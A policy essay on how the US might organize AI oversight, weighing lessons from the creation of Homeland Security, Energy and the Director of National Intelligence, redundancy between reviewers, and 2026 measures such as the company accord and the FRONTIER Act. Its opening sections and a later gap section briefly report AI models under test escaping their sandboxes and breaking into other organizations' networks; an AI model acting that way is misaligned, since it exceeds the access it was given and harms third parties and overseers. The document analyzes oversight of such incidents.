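# Where to House US AI Oversight: Lessons from Homeland Security, Energy and National Intelligence

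## What AI oversight involves and who does it in the United States now

AI oversight is government work to learn what AI companies and their systems are doing, and to make the companies change something when a system causes or threatens harm. The United States has no single agency for it. Regulators of medicine, transport and trade apply their existing laws to AI products, and a center in the Commerce Department tests the most capable models. Since October 2026, a task force that reports to the president has been responsible for coordinating the federal effort.

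Congress has not settled whether to gather this work in one place, or in what kind of institution. The leading bills would create an office inside the Commerce Department. Congress faced similar questions after the oil shortages of the 1970s and again after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and responded by merging agencies or setting a new office over them. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026), a former technology counselor to the commerce secretary, calls on Congress to appoint a commission to study AI, much as it appointed one after September 11. The commission would have six months to issue a first report on what the federal role should be and how the government should organize itself to carry it out.

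### The jobs that make up oversight

Regulating AI involves at least seven jobs, and an agency can do some of them without the others. Several times in 2026, companies disclosed that a model being tested in a closed environment had reached the internet and entered another organization's computers without permission. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had reported four such cases by the end of September, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed tests in which their models reached beyond the test environment. Each job would address such an incident at a different point.

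| Job | What officials do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | Write down what good practice is | A guide to sealing off the computers on which companies test a model's hacking skills |
| Testing models | Measure a model's abilities and behavior themselves | Government staff give a model a set of break-in tasks and count how many it completes |
| Licensing or approving | Decide whether a company may go ahead | A company may not release the model until an agency has accepted the test results |
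| Receiving incident reports | Collect accounts of what went wrong | A company tells the agency within days that its model entered a stranger's network |
| Investigating | Establish the facts independently of the company | Officials demand the logs and question the engineers |
| Ordering corrections | Require a specific change | The company must cut its test machines off from the internet, or withdraw the model |
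| Punishing violations | Seek or impose fines, damages or criminal penalties | Prosecutors charge a company that hid the intrusion |

Standards and testing can be voluntary, since a company may adopt a standard or provide a model for testing without a law requiring it. Licenses, correction orders and penalties require legal authority. A federal agency has only the powers Congress has given it, and a company can ignore an order that the agency has no power to issue.

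The jobs also conflict with one another. People tell more to an office that cannot punish them, which is why pilots send confidential safety reports to NASA rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend their licenses. An agency that has approved a product also has some reason to judge its own decision leniently when the product fails. For air crashes, a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates and makes recommendations, and the FAA decides what to order. Different AI oversight jobs may therefore belong in different agencies.

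### The forms a home can take

A department is a cabinet-level organization of the executive branch, established by an act of Congress and headed by a secretary. A bureau is part of a department and answers to its secretary. In this sense, the FAA is a bureau of the Department of Transportation, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a bureau of the Department of Commerce. A bureau can rely on its department's lawyers, budget staff and political standing, but it has to compete with the department's other business for the secretary's attention.

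An independent commission is a regulator run by several members with fixed terms, which Congress sets up to stand apart from the departments. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is an example. (The commission that Baird proposes is something else, a temporary panel that would write a report and regulate nobody.)

A coordinating office directs or aligns agencies that remain in other departments. The Director of National Intelligence heads such an office. The director has to get results from the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, and the FBI, which is part of the Justice Department, but does not run either agency.

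A central AI body, meaning one federal organization with lead responsibility for overseeing AI developers, could be an office, a commission or a department. The alternative is distributed oversight, in which existing regulators handle AI within the sectors they regulate or under the laws they enforce.

### How to recognize trouble

One problem that recurs when governments reorganize is turf conflict, a dispute between agencies or congressional committees over who holds authority, money, staff or information. Outsiders could see it when two agencies give a company contradictory instructions about the same model, or when one agency refuses to share test results that another needs.

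An agency reaches operational capacity when it has the staff, money, legal powers and systems to do its main job reliably. For an agency that tests AI models, a good sign would be that its own staff finished testing before the launch date for several releases in a row. An opening ceremony or a full organization chart is not evidence of operational capacity.

Capture occurs when an agency's decisions persistently favor the industry it regulates over the public purpose in its statute. It is the hardest failure to detect because an agency may side with a company when the company is right, so a single decision is weak evidence. It is fairer to suspect capture when, over several years, an agency's leaders repeatedly overrule their own technical staff, nearly always in the companies' favor, without giving sound reasons.

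### Federal arrangements in December 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump signed *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an order directing executive agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The change applies to correspondence, websites, reports and other nonstatutory documents, but agencies can leave existing regulations and contracts as they are (Dickey, *AI by any other name*).

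The order defines superintelligence using federal law's existing definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set, such as a bank's credit-scoring program. In the industry, the word usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability. The president's science adviser had 60 days to propose matching legislation, but Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, expects Congress to keep the term "artificial intelligence". Agencies use the terms inconsistently. In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Giella (2026) found both side by side on State Department and Energy Department pages in early December.

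#### Existing regulators and prosecutors

Much of the binding law on AI comes from regulators that Congress created for other purposes. The Food and Drug Administration reviews many medical devices that contain AI before they go on sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order a recall of cars whose driving software is dangerous, and the FTC can sue a company that deceives customers about what its AI does. Within its own field, such an agency may do most of the seven jobs. But a general-purpose model is neither a medical device nor a car, and its developer can do a lot, including the kind of testing that went wrong in 2026, before any product reaches a sector regulator. The White House nonetheless favored relying on existing regulators in its legislative framework of March 2026.

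The Justice Department shares the job of punishing AI misconduct. Dille (2026) reported in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* that the department formed a task force in November to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. On December 3 the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors who evaluate compliance programs at firms that develop, deploy or use AI. These programs are the internal systems companies use to try to prevent and catch lawbreaking. The department intends to prosecute AI misconduct under existing law but does not want to be a "general regulator" of the technology, according to Smalley (2026) in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*. It therefore leaves preventive work, especially licensing, to others.

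#### The Commerce Department's testing center

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, deal with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing center that started at NIST as the AI Safety Institute. CAISI can measure what a model does, but it has no licensing power to hold a model back. NIST, its parent agency, is poorly suited to licensing because, as Baird points out, it builds consensus standards and is not a regulator.

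Trump gave agencies further work on AI security in an executive order of June 2, 2026. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the order's purpose as strengthening AI-enabled cyber defenses and coordinating with industry on secure deployment. Its measures include classified benchmarks for AI models and a cybersecurity clearinghouse, according to the summary of *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. That summary is machine-generated and has not yet been reviewed.

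The order, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, ends with standard provisions that show the limits of what a president can do alone. Agencies must carry out the order within existing law and with whatever money Congress has appropriated, and nobody gains a right to enforce it in court. A president can direct agencies to work on AI, but only Congress can create new legal powers over companies.

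#### The company accord

For frontier developers the administration chose a voluntary agreement. On the day of the renaming order, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino sets out its four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended hacking.
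- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls again.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that repairs happen.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. The private sector therefore still handles standards, testing and correction, and the reports go to the board. Nobody needs a license, and a company that breaks its commitments faces no new penalty. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance also praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

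The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into "laws or regulations", a reference that Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls vague. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the accord as only "a start". The accord may already have some indirect legal weight. Smalley reports that Justice Department officials, in their December guidance, cited it on the need for rigorous internal controls. If a company neglected those controls and then came under criminal investigation, prosecutors might measure it against the accord.

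#### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the signing, on October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on social media. According to the post, reproduced in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026), the force is both to promote AI, by coordinating federal efforts to keep the United States in the lead, and to protect the interests and improve the lives of Americans.

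Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the Force. Its other members include FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The group reports to Trump and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, so the chairman of an independent commission sits on a body that answers directly to the president. Trump said the group would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies.

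The Force has a thin legal basis. No act of Congress created it, and Trump did not say what powers it would have, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted at the time. The members adopted a charter in mid-October (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026). Clayton said in an interview that they used their first meeting, on October 15, to set up protocols, a risk study and several committees (Reuters, *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, 2026). The Force began on a 120-day clock and told AI labs to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). If the clock started with the October 15 meeting, it runs out in mid-February 2027.

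The Force is a coordinating office with no statute of its own, so it cannot fine a lab that stays silent. An agency that already has the power to impose a penalty would have to do so, such as the FTC or the Justice Department. The Justice Department has its own AI task force, which is its main link to Clayton's group. The two bodies are easy to confuse, and Giella credits Clayton's group with the Justice Department's compliance guidance.

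### Three earlier reorganizations

Clayton's regular post, unlike the Force, is established by statute. It came from one of three reorganizations in which Congress responded to a crisis by changing who reported to whom.

Congress created the Department of Energy in 1977, after the oil embargo of 1973 and the fuel shortages of the following years. The new department combined the Federal Energy Administration, the Energy Research and Development Administration, the Federal Power Commission and parts of several other agencies.

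After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress created the Department of Homeland Security. It voted in November 2002 to merge all or part of 22 agencies into the new department, including the Coast Guard, the Customs Service and the Secret Service.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence was also a response to those attacks, and to the 9/11 Commission's finding that intelligence agencies had failed to share what they knew. In December 2004, Congress placed a director over the agencies but did not merge or move them.

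## Deciding whether a reorganization would fix the problem

Congress can respond to a failure of oversight without reorganizing anything. It can create a legal power, raise a budget or require two agencies to exchange files, and these steps are usually quicker than a merger. Major reorganizations can take several years to carry out fully, according to GAO's *Government Reorganization* (2018). (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits federal agencies for Congress.)

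Whether a merger is worth the wait depends on why the failure happened. It may be that agencies don't share what they know, that nobody has the legal power to act, that nobody has the expertise to judge the danger, or that one agency has conflicting duties.

### Finding the cause

These four causes look much the same from outside, because in each case a danger appears and nobody corrects it. An investigator can tell them apart by taking one real failure and asking four questions in order.

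1. Did one agency hold information that another agency needed?
2. If every agency had known everything, could any official have lawfully made the company change course?
3. If an official had that power, did the government have people who could judge whether to use it?
4. If the knowledge, power and skill were all there, did the agency hold back because acting would have hurt another of its duties?

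The order matters because each question sets aside the problem raised by the one before. If an agency never heard of a danger, its failure to act is not evidence that it lacked the skill to deal with it. A case can also have several causes, and fixing only one may leave the danger in place.

| Cause | Smallest remedy that could work | Could a merger cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies do not share information | A legal duty to share, a common database, staff posted to each other's offices | Sometimes, if the agencies that hold the information and those that need it all join |
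| Nobody has the legal power | A statute that gives the power to an existing official | No |
| Nobody has the expertise | Money, higher pay, specialists on loan | Only if the experts exist but work in scattered offices |
| One agency has conflicting duties | An outside reviewer, or a separate office for one of the duties | No, and it may add new conflicts |

A merger is most useful when agencies fail to share information, since it puts them under one boss who can order them to cooperate. It does little when the people in charge are the obstacle. After the June 2026 executive order on AI security, administration officials told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to The Wall Street Journal. Moving CAISI into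 a larger department would have left it under the same president.

Legal power is different because a merger only combines the powers that the agencies already have. If none of ten agencies can order a company to withdraw a model, a department made of all ten cannot either. A merger bill may contain a new power, but Congress could give the same power to an existing agency. For example, a July 2026 bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems that it considers capable of "catastrophic harm" (Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*).

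A merger can bring scattered specialists together, but it does not train new ones, and expertise costs money. In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, circulated a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, which then had $15 million, and let the center pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale allows, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026).

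It is easier to allege that an agency's duties conflict than to prove it. After the financial crisis, the Gulf oil spill and the nuclear meltdown in Japan, policymakers overhauled the regulators involved. They believed that an agency does its job worse when it combines regulation with other work. Carrigan (2012) set out to test this belief in *Structured to Fail* because so many people took it for granted. The mere fact that an agency has two duties is therefore weak evidence that they conflict. An investigator should look for a decision in which one duty gave way to the other.

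A milder version of the problem arises when an agency checks its own work. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) helps set the classified standard for advanced cyber abilities and also decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside expert can catch the NSA's errors. It proposes a small change in which federally funded research centers, which already have secure buildings and cleared staff, would assess the models, and the agencies would keep the final decision.

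### A present gap: models that break out during testing

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI startup Hugging Face without anyone at OpenAI intending it. The government has no reliable way to learn of such an incident or make the developer fix the cause.

Poor sharing between agencies does not seem to be the main problem. The public knows of the 2026 incidents largely because companies disclosed them, and nothing suggests that one agency was holding reports that another needed. The missing information is inside the companies, and merging agencies would not make them disclose it.

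The second question exposes the gap, because the company accord is voluntary and the June order expressly creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. Officials have had to use laws written for other purposes. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that in June, amid concerns about safety at Anthropic, the administration issued a letter imposing export controls. Export law can limit who gets a model, but it is poorly suited to making a company seal off its test computers.

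Expertise is a lesser problem, because the Commerce center can already test models, though on a small budget. Giving the commerce secretary power over developers would create a conflict of duties, because the department would be regulating an industry whose products it helps sell abroad. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* describes Commerce's role in promoting AI exports as well as developing standards.

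The diagnosis is therefore a lack of legal power, and the smallest remedy is a statute. Trahan and Obernolte introduced one in July, the FRONTIER Act, a revised version of their June draft. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out its main provisions:

- A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write rules and receive reports of critical safety incidents, which include loss of control over a model.
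- A developer that breaks the reporting rules could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day.
- The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

This would close only part of the gap. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Most of the intrusions that companies disclosed in 2026 would probably fall far short of that, so the secretary could not address them with an emergency order. Large developers would have to follow published safety plans that meet federal minimum requirements, and the attorney general could seek fines from any that did not. But the summary lists no general power to order a specific repair after an ordinary lapse. LawAI, which studies AI law, had already argued that the June draft needed somewhat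 stronger federal authority.

### GAO's questions for a proposed reorganization

Even if the diagnosis points to a reorganization, the plan for it can still be bad. GAO published its questions for assessing such plans in June 2018, when the first Trump administration was preparing to reorganize the whole executive branch. They fall into four groups.

- **Goals and outcomes:** Is this a job for the federal government, or could a state or a private body do it better? Does the plan have measurable goals? What would it cost, and who would pay the upfront costs?
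- **Process:** Did the planners consult Congress, employees and the public? What evidence supports the plan? Does it deal with overlapping programs and long-standing management problems?
- **Implementation:** Who is in charge, and does that person have a dedicated team? What are the milestones? How will the agency keep delivering its services during the change?
- **Workforce:** Will the agency have the skills it needs? How will it recruit for jobs that are hard to fill, and keep the commitment of the people it already has?

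Some of these questions are especially hard for an AI office. It needs a measurable goal, such as "finish testing nine in ten new frontier models before release", rather than "become a world leader in AI testing". The question about continued services is also pressing, because developers will keep releasing new models every few months while the testers change buildings and computer systems.

GAO has used the questions itself. It assessed a reorganization of the US Agency for International Development against 11 practices from the guide (GAO) and later examined a plan to reorganize the government's personnel office (GAO).

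The guide has no passing score. Most of its questions begin with "how" or "to what extent", so two readers can reach different verdicts on the same plan. Many concern savings and staff cuts, which were among the aims of the 2017 effort. The questions are also more useful for spotting a careless plan than one aimed at the wrong problem. A merger could have clear milestones, a capable team and happy employees, and still not give the government the legal power it lacked.

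GAO also asks whether a plan deals with fragmentation, overlap and duplication. It defines fragmentation as several agencies working in the same broad area, overlap as agencies having similar goals or activities, and duplication as agencies doing the same thing for the same people. GAO speaks of reducing these or managing them better, so a plan could keep some overlap on purpose.

### When two reviewers are better than one

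The classic defense of overlap is a 1969 article by the political scientist Martin Landau, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. It opens with a flight that developed a rudder problem. The pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft, and explained afterward that all planes have such safety factors built in. Landau argues that an airliner is reliable because it is "a very redundant system". Reformers who remove all duplication from government may also remove its backups, so that one agency's mistake affects the whole government.

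A second reviewer can catch most of what the first one misses. Suppose two agencies review the same AI models and each misses 10% of the dangerous ones, for unrelated reasons. The second will catch nine-tenths of the dangerous models that the first let through, so together they miss 1%.

That result depends on the reviewers being independent. Suppose the second agency just repeats the first agency's finding half the time. In those cases the pair miss 10%, the same as one reviewer, and in the other half they miss 1%. The average is 5.5%, so half the benefit of independence is lost.

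Two reviewers also raise more false alarms than one. If each independently flags 5% of safe models by mistake, both will clear 90.25% of safe models (95% of 95%). At least one will wrongly flag the other 9.75%, nearly twice as many as a single reviewer would.

| Arrangement | Dangerous models missed | Safe models wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 5% |
| Two independent reviewers, either can stop a release | 1% | 9.75% |
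| The same, but the second repeats the first half the time | 5.5% | 7.4% |
| Two independent reviewers, both must object to stop a release | 19% | 0.25% |

In the last row, where a release stops only if both agencies object, the pair do worse than one reviewer alone because a single mistaken approval can let a dangerous model out. C. F. Larry Heimann's *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (1993) makes a similar argument about NASA. Adding a unit can reduce one type of error while increasing the other, depending on how the organization combines the units' decisions. A bill that creates a second reviewer therefore has to specify whether a release goes ahead when the two disagree.

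Other critics doubt that real agencies behave like independent parts. Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) uses the protection of nuclear facilities to describe three ways in which backups can fail to improve safety. One fault can disable both the original and the backup, people relax when they believe somebody else is also watching, and an organization that feels safer may take bigger risks. Michael Ting's *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) adds that two agencies can each leave the effort to the other, so a pair sometimes does worse than one agency that shares its political superiors' goals.

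Independence is difficult to achieve in AI oversight. Safety claims still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on outside assessors that the companies select, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026). A government reviewer who reads the same company reports would often repeat their errors. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to retain an independent verification organization, which is a government-licensed private auditor. The auditor could see unredacted records at any time, but the developer would still be its client. The bill would also have GAO report every year on whether these auditors remain independent of the industry.

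Before merging two agencies that both test models, Congress should find out whether they gather their own data and use different methods. If they do, the merged agency could miss dangers that one of the two would have caught, and that harm could outweigh the savings in salaries. If both agencies depend on the same company results, merging them would do much less harm.

### The politics of agency design

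The political scientist Terry Moe wrote in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective." In his account, an agency's structure results from a fight between interest groups and the politicians who answer to them. This conflicts with the assumption made so far that the people who design agencies want them to work.

The winners of that fight want control, but they know they may lose the next election and leave the agency to their opponents. Moe developed this idea of political uncertainty in *The Politics of Structural Choice* (1990). To protect their victory, the winners may bind the agency with detailed rules and limit future presidents' control over it, even if this makes it slower.

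The losers usually have enough votes to demand a compromise, and they use those votes to weaken the agency. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, one of Moe's cases, is an example. The 1972 law that created the commission normally required it to invite outside groups to draft safety standards before writing its own. That gave industry a part in the process and slowed the commission down. Congress dropped the requirement in 1981.

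David Lewis applied similar reasoning to presidents. A president generally wants agencies that take direction, while members of Congress who distrust the president prefer insulated ones, such as independent commissions. Lewis's *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* finds that insulated agencies last longer than others. A compromise meant to limit one president can therefore also limit several later ones.

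Control can also shift without any change in the law. In November 2026, the Associated Press reported that officials at the Commerce testing center had been told to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). The center, by then called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), was still in the same place on the organization chart.

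Moe's account would predict several features of the AI bills. The FRONTIER Act gives the under secretary only "narrow" authority to make rules. A provisional emergency order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90. If the developer asks for a hearing, the secretary has to justify the order. In the June draft, the main duties on developers would have lapsed after three years, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) points out. That draft also protected whistleblowers. The July bill does not, so an employee could still report a danger to the under secretary but might lose their job for it, which the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* criticizes.

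None of this proves sabotage. An official who can halt a company's main product should probably have to explain the decision and renew it. It is rarely possible to tell from a bill's text whether a limit is a fair safeguard or a deliberate weakness, so choosing between the political account and the official reasons requires other evidence.

One test is whether the plan addresses the stated problem. If certain agencies did not share information, a plan meant to fix that should connect them. A plan that leaves them out and includes agencies that had nothing to do with the failure is suspicious. Dara Cohen, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Barry Weingast examined this pattern in the case of Homeland Security.

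The drafting history of the June order is also evidence. An earlier version proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, and the version that Trump signed made review voluntary (The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*). The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that officials reportedly edited the order to meet industry concerns. That favors the political account, but the reason for the change may also have been legal, because a president cannot create a new duty to submit models without authority from Congress. Internal memos could settle the matter. They would support the official reason if the lawyers objected first, and the political account if the change followed a request from the companies and no lawyer had raised a problem.

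It also helps to check whether lawmakers change their minds when a new president takes office. If the same members want an independent commission under one president and an ordinary bureau under the next, while the danger from AI and the law stay the same, their preference is mostly about who will be in charge.

The last test comes after the bill passes, because authorizing $100 million a year for a testing center only permits Congress to spend that much. A separate appropriations bill has to provide the money. If the sponsors push for the full amount and the hiring powers that go with it, they probably meant what they said about expertise. If they leave the center at $15 million while fighting over which department should run it, the political account explains their behavior better.

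## Choosing which agencies to merge: the Department of Homeland Security

In 2002, the best-known government failure before September 11 was that the FBI and the CIA had not combined what they knew about the hijackers. When Congress created the Department of Homeland Security that November, it left both agencies out. It included the Coast Guard, which had spent most of its time on work such as rescuing boaters and policing fisheries, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which mostly dealt with storms and floods. Critics have argued that this choice of agencies damaged work unrelated to terrorism. The figures for the Coast Guard and FEMA only partly support that argument.

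### From a White House office to a department

President George W. Bush first tried a coordinating office. On October 8, 2001, he set up the Office of Homeland Security in the White House under Tom Ridge, until then the governor of Pennsylvania. Ridge could advise the president and bring agencies together, but the departments kept their staff and budgets.

Many members of Congress wanted a stronger post, held by someone the Senate would confirm and committees could question. The administration resisted for months, arguing that a department was unnecessary and would distract from the war on terrorism. At a Senate hearing in 2002, a senator recalled that lawmakers had wanted to write a cabinet-level post into the USA PATRIOT Act the year before, but the White House had asked them not to.

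By the spring of 2002, bills to create a homeland security department were pending in both houses of Congress. White House chief of staff Andrew Card had a handful of aides draft the president's plan in secret, in the emergency bunker under the White House. The secrecy kept departments from lobbying to hold on to their agencies, but it also kept most of the people who ran those agencies from telling the drafters what work the agencies did besides security.

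Bush announced the plan on June 6, 2002. *Homeland Security*, a history by the Congressional Research Service (CRS), attributes the change of course largely to pressure from Congress. A separate CRS study of Ridge's office suggests that the office's limited success may also have prompted the proposal. The White House's stated reason, in *The Department of Homeland Security*, was that one department should replace a "confusing patchwork" of government activities.

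The House passed a bill in July, but the Senate stalled over personnel rules. Bush wanted freedom to rewrite the department's systems for pay and discipline and to exclude employees from union bargaining on national security grounds. Most Senate Democrats objected. Republicans campaigned on the delay and won control of the Senate in November, and the final law gave Bush most of what he wanted. The department had to consult the unions before it changed the rules, but it did not need their consent. But a federal judge blocked central parts of the new system in 2005, and the department later abandoned it.

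Bush signed the Homeland Security Act on November 25, 2002. According to Moore's *Creation of DHS, intelligence office a 'cautionary tale'*, the department had to open 60 days later, so it filled many of its top jobs with officials who already held posts elsewhere in government. Most of the 22 agencies moved on March 1, 2003.

### Why the FBI and the CIA stayed out

Officially, the FBI and the CIA were left out because both had large duties beyond homeland security. The FBI investigates bank robbery, fraud and corruption as well as terrorism, and it works with Justice Department prosecutors. The CIA gathers intelligence abroad for the president and the whole government. The new department would have a small intelligence office to analyze their reports but would not run either agency.

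This is a sensible rule, but it would also have excluded the Coast Guard. In the two years before the attacks, the Coast Guard devoted 62% of its operating hours to missions that the 2002 law classed as unrelated to homeland security. Ridge advised against including it, but the White House overruled him. A House committee also voted to keep it out, but did not prevail.

Political strength explains the pattern better. The FBI and the CIA had powerful defenders, and a fight over either could have defeated the bill. Both were also changing their counterterrorism work, which gave officials a practical reason not to move them. Because both stayed out of the new department, the merger did not put them under one head. Congress returned to that problem in 2004, when it created the Director of National Intelligence.

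### The argument that the merger was meant to shrink other work

In *Crisis Bureaucracy*, Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast (2006) asked why Bush dropped his opposition to a homeland security department, and why he then proposed one far larger than anyone else had. They built on political accounts of agency design, such as Moe's, by adding two features of the period after September 11. A crisis makes it hard for a president to block legislation, and nobody can predict the effects of a very large reorganization with much confidence.

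On the first question, they argue that Bush partly wanted to avoid losing a major fight in Congress. On the second, they make the more controversial claim that he supported such a large department partly to advance domestic goals unrelated to security, including less regulation.

A merger can weaken programs for clean water or ship safety without any politician voting against them. Congress moves an agency into a department whose leaders expect the public to judge them on terrorism. The agency receives new security duties without enough new money to cover them. Its managers then take staff and equipment from its legacy mandates, the duties it had before the move, even though the law still requires that work.

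Cohen and colleagues also argue that the merger harmed homeland security itself. A department with so many unrelated duties is harder to run, and the resources it took from those duties did not necessarily go to the most urgent threats.

The main budget evidence comes from a later paper by one of the three, *Running Aground* (Cuéllar 2007). It reports that the White House insisted the merger add nothing to total costs, although GAO had warned that the merger could succeed only with substantial budget increases. By the department's own figures, the share of its resources going to work other than homeland security fell from 40% in 2003 to 10% in 2006. Its regular budget barely grew over those years, so the amount of money going to that other work fell too.

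Changes in labeling could explain part of this steep fall. The Coast Guard, for example, began to count drug and migrant patrols as homeland security only after the 2002 law put them in that category. It is also unclear from the total whether the merger caused the decline or September 11 would have caused it anyway. Data on a single agency before and after its move are more useful for that.

### The Coast Guard's hours

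The Coast Guard records how long its ships, boats and aircraft spend on each mission. According to Cuéllar, between the September 11 attacks and March 2003, hours spent on protecting marine life fell by a third, on marine safety by 43% and on environmental protection by 64%. The Coast Guard didn't join the department until March 1, 2003, so nearly all of the drop came before the move.

The more likely cause is the sudden demand for port security. GAO's *Relationship between Resources Used and Results Achieved Needs to Be Clearer* (2004) gives a pre-attack baseline of 19,291 hours a year for that mission, compared with 254,640 in fiscal 2003. Somebody would have had to guard the ports whichever department the Coast Guard belonged to.

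If the merger itself caused the damage, the older missions should have kept shrinking after 2003. The first two columns of the table use figures from GAO, and the rest use figures from the department's inspector general.

| Mission | Yearly hours before the attacks | Fiscal 2003 | Fiscal 2005 | Fiscal 2008 | Fiscal 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting fisheries and marine life | 91,255 | 67,576 | 88,712 | 105,769 | 93,616 |
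| Search and rescue | 82,689 | 64,383 | 74,974 | 61,321 | 55,934 |
| Buoys and other navigation aids | 112,148 | 110,456 | 114,469 | 106,638 | 98,819 |
| Icebreaking and ice patrols | 11,935 | 17,217 | 11,398 | 11,938 | 10,747 |
| Total for these four | 298,027 | 259,632 | 289,553 | 285,666 | 259,116 |

Fisheries work recovered and had passed its old level by 2008. Search and rescue did not, but that work depends on how many people call for help. The four missions together were 13% below the baseline in 2003, 3% below in 2005 and 13% below again in 2011. By then the Coast Guard's total hours were also falling, partly because its ships and aircraft were old.

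The inspector general's reports were more favorable, but the increase they show in hours on non-security missions seems to come from comparing six missions with four. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Annual Review of Mission Performance United States Coast Guard (FY 2006)* (2008) put those hours about 16% above the baseline, and its *Annual Review of the United States Coast Guard's Mission Performance (FY 2011)* (2012) still had them 10% above. Both percentages imply a baseline of about 298,000 hours, which is the total for the four missions in the table. The later figures also include marine safety and environmental protection, which added almost 73,000 hours in 2006. The increase disappears when the same missions are compared.

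The balance between old and new work partly recovered inside the department. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Annual Review of the United States Coast Guard's Mission Performance (FY 2008)* (2009) shows that the non-security share of hours fell from 62% before the attacks to 37% in 2004, then rose to 45% in 2008. The strongest version of the critics' argument would not lead us to expect that recovery.

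Hours are a crude measure of effort. Hill complains in *Giving More Than 100%* that hours are counted without distinguishing among cutters, small boats and aircraft, so an hour in a harbor launch counts the same as an hour in a large ship at sea. Because the new port patrols relied partly on small boats, the growth in total hours probably overstates the growth in effort.

### Safety and environmental work

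Ship and aircraft hours are least useful for measuring marine safety and environmental protection, the two missions that most concerned Cuéllar. GAO points out that staff do most of this work on foot, inspecting ships in port and visiting facilities on shore, so a 64% fall in those hours could leave most of the work unaffected. Cuéllar doubts that this justifies leaving the two missions out of an audit, since inspectors also need boats and the Coast Guard records hours for both missions.

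Spending is better evidence because it includes the cost of inspectors. Cuéllar reports that annual Coast Guard spending on environmental protection fell from over $250 million in 2001 to less than $150 million in 2005. The cuts began before the merger, but spending did not recover afterward.

Rulemaking slowed too. The Coast Guard issued about 3.8 safety or environmental rules a year in the last six years of the Clinton administration, 2.6 in Bush's first two years and 2 in the agency's first four years in the department. These numbers are small, and the decline again started before the move. Stronger evidence is that the Coast Guard postponed a set of rules on responding to large oil spills and blamed its counterterrorism workload.

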